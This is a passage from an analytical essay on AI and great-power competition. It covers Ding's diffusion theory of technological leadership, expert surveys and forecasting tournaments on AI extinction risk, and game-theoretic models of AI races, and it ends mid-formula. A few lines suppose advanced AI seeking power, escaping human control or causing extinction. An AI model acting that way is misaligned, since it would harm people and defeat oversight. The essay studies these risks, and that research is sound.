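*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Ding, 2024) studies those precedents and is the fullest attempt so far to analyse AI and great-power competition using the standard methods of political science. Jeffrey Ding, who teaches political science at George Washington University, tests two competing explanations of economic leadership on three historical cases and a statistical dataset before turning to the United States and China. The book won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book in international relations. The Centre for the Governance of AI, the group best known for speculative work on AI, helped to produce this conventional work of political science. The book grew out of Ding's doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), in which he thanked Dafoe and called the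 Centre his "intellectual nest" at Oxford.

Ding asks which countries gain economic leadership from a technological revolution and says little about catastrophe. His answer still matters for the argument about AI races, because Dafoe traced their danger to the size of the gains from being ahead. If most of the gains go to the country that uses AI most widely, a lead of a few months in building it is worth less. Governments would then have less reason to cut corners to get that lead, but a race would be safer only if they believed this.

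### Two explanations of technological leadership

The older explanation is that countries pull ahead through leading sectors, which are new industries that grow very fast. A country dominates innovation in one of them and collects monopoly profits while its rivals catch up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner summarising the history of great powers in these terms. Governments that accept this explanation will want to train the best scientists and stop their discoveries from leaking abroad.

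Ding's alternative concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and depend on further inventions in the industries that adopt them. In his account, the country that adopts the technology most widely gains the most, whoever invented it.

Electricity shows why this takes so long. In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), a podcast from the European think tank ECIPE, Ding described American factories in which one steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners first used electric motors to drive groups of machines, which left much of the old layout in place. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory accordingly. Electrification took about four decades to raise productivity across the economy.

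The two explanations differ in ways historians can check. If leading sectors matter most, the country that innovates first should grow quickly, through one or two industries. If diffusion matters most, growth should come late and across many industries, and the country that adopts the technology most widely should benefit. Ding expects that country to have "skill infrastructure," his term for schools, universities and technical associations that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

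### Three industrial revolutions

| Case | If leading sectors matter most | If diffusion matters most | What happened, on Ding's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1780–1840 | Fast growth led by cotton textiles | Slow, broad growth as iron machinery spreads | Britain passed France and the Netherlands, gradually and across many industries |
| United States, 1870–1914 | Germany gains most, through chemicals | The country that spreads new manufacturing methods gains most | The United States overtook Britain |
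| Japan, 1960–2000 | Japan overtakes the United States through electronics | The United States stays ahead by using computers more widely | Japan's catch-up stalled in the 1990s |

Both theories are compatible with Britain's rise, so in the first case Ding has to show how Britain rose. He argues that James Watt and the other famous inventors mattered less than a large supply of mechanics who could install and adapt iron machines. Some historians credit Britain's coal instead. Ding replies that the Netherlands already had cheap coal when iron machinery began to spread, but benefited less than Britain. This is useful process tracing, because the Dutch should have done better if cheap coal had been enough.

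In the second industrial revolution, the crucial technology was interchangeable manufacture, in which machine tools make standard parts. American firms used it to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. German chemists were more advanced, but the United States had closer links between research centres, entrepreneurs and engineers, as Ding told Schneider in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. Public land-grant universities taught practical mechanical engineering across the country.

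Japan is the hardest case for the leading-sector theory to explain. Japanese firms took large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and in a late-1980s poll, more Americans were worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat. Japan reached about 90% of the American level of total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, and then stalled. Ding blames a shortage of software engineers. Japan had built excellent departments at a few universities, while the United States trained programmers in many more places and also drew on immigrants. He accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also held Japan back.

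### How hard a test the cases provide

Ding tested the leading-sector theory on cotton, German chemicals and Japanese electronics, which are its standard examples, so its defenders cannot easily object that he chose the wrong cases. A theory loses more credibility when it fails under the conditions that suit it best than when it fails in an unpromising case.

Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose the leading-sector theory gave Japan an 80% chance of overtaking the United States because of its position in electronics, while the diffusion theory gave it a 10% chance. Japan did not overtake, which had a 20% chance under the first theory and a 90% chance under the second, so the outcome multiplies the odds in favour of diffusion by 4.5. If Japan had been weak in electronics, and even the leading-sector theory had given it only a 20% chance, its failure would have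 multiplied the odds by only about 1.1.

The test is also weaker because the main cases Ding tests his theory on are the ones that suggested it. He told ECIPE that he had gone to these cases looking for lessons about AI and found that the evidence didn't fit the standard story. A theory drawn from three episodes can be expected to fit them. Ding also had some freedom in choosing which technology to follow. For the first industrial revolution, his thesis considers iron, the steam engine and the factory system as candidates. His checks on timing and the breadth of growth limit this freedom, but he still has no fourth industrial revolution to test the theory on.

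The book's statistical chapter partly addresses this problem by looking beyond the great powers. Across nineteen advanced and emerging economies, it finds that countries with stronger software engineering education had more computerisation, as the theory predicts. But the study is model-based, and a country that trains many programmers is probably also richer and better governed than one that doesn't. The chapter also tests only the first half of the theory, that skills spread technology. The second half, that the spread of technology makes a country a leading power, still rests on the three cases.

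### What the reviewers disputed

*Asia Policy* published four reviews of the book with a reply from Ding (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). The book persuaded Drezner, who had himself summarised the leading-sector view, that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors. He doubted that the theory was useful for the present, arguing that it explains only the past unless someone can identify a general-purpose technology beforehand, and that no politician will plan for a lag of several decades. He also thought the book "devoid of politics" because it contains little about who wins and loses when a technology spreads.

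Ding answered that researchers can make a fair attempt at identifying such technologies early. One method is to find patents that use a technology's vocabulary and count how many technical classes they fall into. He largely conceded the point about politics. He suggested that decentralised education systems may respond better to new demands for skills, and that policies to spread technology are hard to pass because their benefits are dispersed. He said that he was responsible for finding the answer and politicians for acting on it, even if they found it inconvenient. He added that they could at least avoid obvious mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

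David Kang made the most damaging objection to the test. He argued that Japan was never likely to catch the United States because it had far fewer people, about a third of America's population by his figure. If he is right, the 80% in the calculation above should have been much lower, and Japan's failure is little evidence for or against either theory. Ding corrected the population figure to about half, and replied that he measures power by a combination of economic size and efficiency, and that Japan's challenge was real by that measure. In the early 1990s Japan's output per head reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%.

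Those two figures can't both come from the same measure, though. Half the population producing 85% as much per head would give a total of about 43%. The 71% presumably reflects market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong. Kang's objection therefore still has some force regarding the size of the economy. But it doesn't explain why Japan stopped gaining in productivity, since a small country can be as efficient as a large one. That halt in productivity gains is the part of the case that best supports Ding.

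Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked Ding to state in advance which education systems work, and he agreed that he had not done so. The institutions changed from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but they all served to spread engineering knowledge. This leaves some risk of circular reasoning, because a researcher could decide that a country's institutions were good after seeing that the technology had spread. Victor Seow, a historian of technology, raised the related question of who decides what counts as successful adoption. Ding has a similar worry about AI. He told ECIPE that Chinese hospitals' announcements that they have integrated the DeepSeek model are really publicity stunts.

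Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI is unlike any earlier technology, because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Ding's reply does not address this question, which is the most important one for the study of advanced AI.

### From electricity to AI

Ding expects AI to follow the old pattern, perhaps a little faster. He dates the technology from 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and showed what deep learning could do, so a four-decade lag would last until 2052. He told ECIPE that the lag has "shrunk a little bit" over time, and that he did not expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030 even in the country that adopts AI first. On this view, the United States is well placed. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding points to China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies and to regulatory obstacles. He and Dafoe have also argued that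 general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly and after a delay, using electricity as their main case.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products, adoption by users, and the slow rearrangement of work that follows. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes only some of them. The limits are especially strict where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The program relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

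The interviewer Jordan Schneider objected to Ding that today's economy may absorb inventions faster, because national markets and venture capital already exist and investors know how much they could gain. Ding answers such points by distinguishing casual use from use that requires a firm to reorganise. Computers also arrived in a modern economy, and they still took decades to show up in the productivity figures.

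AI risk researchers usually raise a different objection, about the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. People had to redesign factories for dynamos and train mechanics for steam engines. An AI system that could do research and engineering might do both kinds of work itself. If so, electricity and the computer are the wrong precedents.

Ding's own theory gives this objection some support. He holds that a shortage of engineers was one of the biggest obstacles to the spread of earlier technologies, and a capable AI engineer that anyone could copy would relieve that shortage. But more engineers, whether human or AI, would not remove every obstacle. Schneider quoted the historian Elting Morison on ironmakers who hesitated to switch to steel because the change threatened the customs and ranks on which their security depended.

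How much AI could shorten the process depends on how much of the delay was due to engineering. Suppose that diffusion takes 40 years, that a share *s* of this time goes on work AI can do, that AI does it *k* times faster, and that the stages follow one another. Diffusion then takes

40 × (1 − s + s/k) years.

If half the delay is engineering and AI makes engineering ten times faster, the 40-year delay falls to 22 years. Even infinitely fast engineering would leave 20. If engineering accounts for nine-tenths of the delay, the same tenfold speed-up cuts the total to under eight years. Nobody has measured engineering's share of the delay for electricity or computers, and Ding's cases do not separate it from the rest. Historians could probably estimate it, and that would do more to settle this dispute than further argument about whether AI is unprecedented.

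### What recent evidence adds

Software is a good place to look for fast diffusion, because programmers can start using AI without rebuilding anything. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a machine-learning classifier to detect AI-written code in more than 80 million contributions to open-source projects between 2019 and 2024. According to the description of the study's published data, AI was writing an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. Nearly all the gains went to experienced programmers, and those early in their careers saw no significant benefit.

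This pattern of wide use and small gains looks a lot like the early years of electricity. It also suggests that AI in 2024 still depended on skilled people to be useful, as Ding would expect. But the data end before AI agents could carry out long projects alone, so they are better evidence about 2024's tools than 2026's.

AI agents have since improved very quickly at freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test agents on real paid projects. An agent passes a project if evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time passed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

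A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the expectation that AI would improve as slowly as the dynamo did. It does not refute the claim about diffusion, because the index measures what agents can do when given a well-defined project. Even the best agent still produces inadequate work more than half the time, and the client has to pay someone to identify which work is inadequate. Narayanan and Kapoor describe obstacles of this kind, although the checking costs will shrink if the score keeps climbing. Productivity statistics over the next few years will be a more direct test of the claim, and Ding has given a date for his prediction.

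A more serious difficulty is that the slow-diffusion argument and the fast scenarios are mostly about different outcomes. Ding's cases explain how long a technology takes to raise productivity across a whole economy. In *AI 2027*, most of the acceleration happens inside a few AI companies, which employ the engineers who built the technology and can adopt it without persuading a hospital or rebuilding a factory. If METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, this one industry is already moving much faster than the historical pattern. AI could also cause a catastrophe before spreading through the rest of the economy, just as the atomic bomb changed world politics in 1945 without any wider diffusion.

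The slow-diffusion argument applies to dangers that require people to hand over control of armies, power grids or banks, since those institutions adopt new technology cautiously. Competition could make them less cautious. Ding studied which countries prospered rather than which took risks, so his cases can't show how much less.

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with members of the *AI 2027* team in the magazine *Asterisk* on where they agreed. Both sides accepted that AI will behave as a normal technology until someone builds what they called strong AGI, roughly a system that could take over human work in general. They also accepted that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Both sides wanted AI companies to be more transparent and governments to watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research.

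That considerably narrows the dispute over the reference class. Both groups would use electricity as a guide to AI over the next few years and would eventually stop, but they disagree about how soon. Both could appear to be right for a while if AI spreads slowly through hospitals and factories while research inside the laboratories speeds up. An official who watched only the productivity statistics would miss the faster research.

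## Can expert judgement stand in for missing data?

When officials cannot judge from statistics or past cases how dangerous AI is, they often ask experts. Expert elicitation means collecting experts' judgements in a structured way, usually as probabilities. The organisers choose the experts, word the questions, and decide whether the experts will see one another's answers and how to combine those answers into a single figure. Each of these choices can change the result. If events later settle the questions, the organisers score the answers.

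### Why political scientists distrust expert forecasts

Much of the distrust of expert judgement goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics for a living, and compared them with what happened. The forecasts were less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation, and specialists did little better on their own subjects than on other people's. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst.

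Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In tournaments funded by the American intelligence community, he and his colleagues found that a small group of forecasters stayed accurate year after year. These "superforecasters" mostly answered questions whose answers would be known within about a year, so the organisers could quickly find out who was accurate.

There is less evidence about longer periods. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and his co-authors scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear weapons, some of which nobody could check until 2022. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Tetlock and his co-authors deliberately chose subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly.

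Political scientists use expert forecasts when they can check them. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, surveyed 568 political scientists in July 2026 for *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). Andrew Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* had already compared the experts' earlier forecasts of 82 events with what happened. The group now publishes some forecasts with a correction for the experts' pessimism, as in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Such a correction requires a record of how often past gloomy forecasts came true, and no such record exists for forecasts of human extinction.

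### Choosing the experts and wording the questions

Katja Grace and various colleagues have run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Two of its five authors, Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, were then in Yale's political science department.

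*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of authors from six publication venues, who were each offered $50 to take part. The survey received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The median probability given for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%.

Both teams randomly gave respondents different versions of some questions. These survey experiments, a method political scientists trust, measure how much wording changes the answers.

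| Survey | First version | Answer | Second version | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? (50% chance) | 45 years | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 122 years |
| 2023 | The same question about tasks | 2047 | The same question about occupations | 2116 |
| 2023 | In how many years will machines have a 50% chance of doing every task? | 17 years | How likely is this within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 34 years (date of a 50% chance) |
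| 2023 | How likely are AI advances to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 5% (median) | How likely is human inability to control AI to cause it? | 10% (median) |

The gap between tasks and occupations may not be due only to wording, because respondents asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs. The last row is harder to excuse. The mean answer was 16.2% for extinction from AI advances and 19.4% for extinction from losing control of AI, but the second is one of the ways the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake about Poland. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys.

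The public can be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, with the lower estimates coming from people who had first seen example odds of other unlikely events. The effect on AI researchers is probably smaller, because they are more used to numbers and many have thought about the question before. But nobody seems to have measured how much smaller, and even a hundredfold effect would turn 5% into 0.05%.

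The result also depends on how the experts' answers are combined. If three experts give 0.1%, 5% and 50%, their median is 5% and their mean is 18%, while averaging the logarithms of their odds, another common method, gives 3.6%. In the 2023 survey, the first question about extinction had a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, because a minority of respondents gave much higher estimates than the rest. Both figures are correct summaries, so a writer can choose the one that better supports their argument.

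A median can also hide how few people answered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI forecasting experts gave a 20% probability that six years of AI progress would soon fit into two, while superforecasters gave 8%. The figures appear to come from a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute.

Survey organisers also have to decide who counts as an expert. In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments made people worry, or because people who were already worried sought them out. An organiser who requires knowledge of safety research will therefore probably get higher estimates than one who requires only skill in machine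 learning, and the survey can't show which estimates are closer to the truth. A response rate can't show this either. Grace and colleagues found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country between respondents and non-respondents in 2016, but they could not compare how worried the two groups were.

In his research agenda, Dafoe attached a warning to the 2016 survey results for three reasons. Nobody knew whether the respondents were well calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. They were not expert forecasters, and they were not experts on the large-scale development of AI. Dafoe added that more careful approaches gave similar dates. All three reasons still hold despite the later surveys.

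### Letting the experts argue

Experts who disagree because they know different things should agree more once they share what they know. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions online within their own group and later with the other group. The institute paid for accuracy and for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

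Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts. The last row comes from a follow-up question in which participants had to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
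| Human extinction from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when the forecasts assumed that AGI would arrive. So the groups disagreed mainly about what advanced AI would do. Teams argued over whether an AI could reach people in remote places, whether it would have any reason to, and whether governments would give it control of critical systems.

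Four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for many years. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, as this explanation would predict. They also overestimated how worried other people would be.

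That may be right, but the discussions were not very good. In comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), several participants said they had exchanged written notes with mostly anonymous team members, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. Readers also pointed out that 51% of experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and that 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views. The tournament is therefore good evidence that this kind of discussion fails to settle the question, but weaker evidence that no discussion could.

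The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% on one side and 0.12% on the other. The institute asked them to find questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. A political scientist would make a similar request of any theory's supporters, asking them to say beforehand what they expect to see.

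In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers without open debate. Saeri and colleagues used this method to study 24 AI risks with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 was above 10%. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%.

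That interval describes uncertainty about the average opinion of experts like these, so it would shrink if more of them took part, even if they were all wrong. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel members had no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Panel members also rated risks within their own specialities, where they may be most concerned. Their figures are far higher than the 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that AI specialists gave in the tournament, but the two studies defined catastrophe differently. An event had to kill about 800 million people to count in the tournament, whereas a loss of $100 billion was enough in the Delphi study.

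### Asking the same people again

One-off surveys can't show whether experts learn from events. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the surveys are meant to map the full range of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public, which little earlier work had done systematically.

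For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute repeated a question it had asked nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040. Both groups now expected AI to matter more. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it would matter as much as agriculture, and 11% that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters had changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts had, and now gave almost the same answers. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

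In 2022 the superforecasters had been much more sceptical about AI progress. The two panels had different members and questions, so they are only roughly comparable, but four years of visible progress seem to have brought the groups closer together than four months of argument did. If so, similar evidence about whether AI systems seek power might also narrow the disagreement about extinction, though it would have to arrive in time to be useful.

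Even experienced organisers can word a question badly. In an early LEAP survey, the institute asked what percentage of the panel would later judge that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and first reported the answers as if they were probabilities. But a forecaster who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they think there is no chance that most of the panel will. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

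### Checking the answers

A forecaster's usual mark is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when they report the probability they believe, so honest forecasters do best on average. Such a rule works well for elections because there are many elections and either side can win.

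Scoring forecasts against outcomes hardly works for extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, a 3% forecast of extinction by that date will get a Brier score of 0.0009, and a 0.4% forecast will get 0.000016. A 50% forecast on an ordinary question scores 0.25, so one such answer would affect a forecaster's overall score far more than the difference between the two extinction forecasts.

Outcomes on many similar questions would help show which estimate is more accurate. If there were 100 independent risks, each with a true probability of 3%, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If each had a probability of 0.4%, the chance would be 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. A century without any of these disasters would therefore be about 14 times as likely under the lower estimate. But there is only one human species, and its survival has a probability of 97% under one estimate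 and 99.6% under the other. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally credible would, after seeing humanity survive, give the lower one a probability of only 50.7%.

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. For questions about the period after 2030, the organisers therefore rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The fifth of participants who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among specialists, though the specialist figure comes from only five people. Superforecasters had an advantage because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have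 known. It is unclear whether being good at predicting other participants' opinions has much to do with being good at predicting extinction.

The institute also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the institute reported that specialists and superforecasters had been almost equally accurate, and that individuals in both groups had failed to beat simple rules such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". Tetlock reported much the same about political experts in 2005, but the tournament's questions favoured such rules more than his had, because many concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably,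 although it did not beat trend extrapolation. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

On AI itself the specialists did better, though both groups expected too little. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
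| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, since language models improved faster than expected at everything. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, while counting the outcomes as a single surprise reduces the ratio to about 3 to 1. The fair figure is somewhere in between.

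Later forecasts may also prove too low. In its LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Such underestimates are a reason to distrust forecasts of when AI will acquire an ability. They are much weaker evidence about whether an able AI would be dangerous, since specialists could predict abilities correctly and still misjudge the danger.

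AI systems may soon make forecasts easy to produce. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that these systems had matched superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objected that no forecaster had reliably beaten the market price it was given on questions taken from prediction markets. Either way, a thousand AI forecasts of extinction could be checked against only one outcome.

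### Should governments use these probabilities?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on experts' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A probability can come from the frequency of similar events or from a well-tested model of how the event would happen, as with an asteroid whose orbit astronomers can calculate. Neither exists for human extinction caused by AI, so they consider the estimates guesses that look more precise than they are. Exaggerating small risks also barely worsens a forecaster's accuracy score. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and that a number from someone's intuition is not such a reason.

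The usual reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose that a licensing scheme would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the disaster's probability is p, the scheme is worth having, on cost alone, when

p × 0.5 × $10 trillion > the cost of the scheme.

At a cost of $10 billion, the scheme pays for itself if p is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects it because of its cost is acting as though p were lower than that, even if they never say so. The reply is correct, but it establishes less than people sometimes claim. At most, the choice implies that the minister puts p below 0.2%, and they may have rejected the scheme for another reason, such as a belief that it wouldn't work.

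The same calculation shows when the experts' disagreement matters. If the scheme costs $10 billion, someone who accepts either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the specialists' 3% should support it. At $200 billion, the break-even probability rises to 4%, and both should oppose it. At $100 billion it is 2%, so the decision depends on which group to believe, which nobody can currently establish. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for expensive measures like the $100 billion scheme, while a very rough estimate is enough for cheap ones.

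Tournament participants' priorities fit this pattern. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters did this even though they thought AI was very unlikely to cause extinction and less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe. But when they divided an imaginary $50 billion after the tournament, assuming nobody was already spending anything on these threats, they put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

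Some researchers put more weight on the figures. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for estimating future biological disasters, while warning that they are not necessarily correct. This is defensible when a calculation needs some number, provided the conclusion is also tested with other numbers. Saeri and colleagues go further, arguing that many risk-management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They also say that small changes to their definitions of harm could move individual risks across the 10% line. If a regulator made that line a legal trigger, which risks were regulated would depend partly on how a questionnaire defined a catastrophe.

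Choosing a policy also requires an estimate of what it would change. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to imagine that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks, and the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe from competitive races fell from 16.6% to about 7%. This is a causal claim about an undefined treatment. They kept the description short to avoid steering the answers, and accept that experts may have imagined different measures. One may have pictured a treaty with China and another a few new safety standards, so a government can't use the fall of about ten percentage points to decide which of them to try.

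## What do mathematical models of a technology race establish?

Saeri and colleagues' panel could estimate the effect of "pragmatic" safety efforts without anyone saying what those efforts were. Formal modelers have to be more specific, because no conclusion follows until they state what each actor can do, what it knows and what it stands to gain.

Political scientists are used to arguments of this kind. Lorentzen, Fravel and Paine (2016), in *Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models*, counted 182 articles with formal models on international relations or comparative politics in six prominent journals between 2006 and 2013. Fifty-four of them offered no empirical evidence. Formal models appeal to AI risk researchers because they don't require past cases, so researchers can use them to study a race for a technology that nobody has built. The same kind of paper can therefore satisfy both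 groups. One well-known model of an AI race began as a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, and a generalisation of it later appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, a mainstream political science journal.

### A race between two teams

That report was by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Team i has a capability c_i and chooses a level of safety s_i, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest

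c_i + 1 − s_i.

Armstrong and colleagues write this score as c_i − s_i, which ranks the teams in the same order. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to a rival, where e is enmity. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

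Suppose that there are two teams, that both capabilities are public knowledge, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, a laggard that lets it win can expect (1 − e)s. To overtake, the laggard must set its own safety just below s − Δ, and it can then expect almost s − Δ. Overtaking does not pay as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have while still winning, which the paper finds is min(1, Δ/e). When Δ is smaller than e, the laggard chooses (1 − e)Δ/e, which is just low enough to stop the leader from adding more precautions. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

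With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The laggard's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it loses and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is zero. If the teams are exactly level, the leader's safety is zero and disaster is certain, even if enmity is slight.

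A lead of 0.3 means the trailing competitor would have to accept a risk of disaster 30 percentage points higher to catch up. Nobody knows how much extra risk a real AI company would need to take to catch up with a rival, or whether taking more risk would help it much.

### What the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger depends on information. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

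| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rival's, but the other two rows rank in opposite order. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take most of the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind.

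Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, luck matters as well. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

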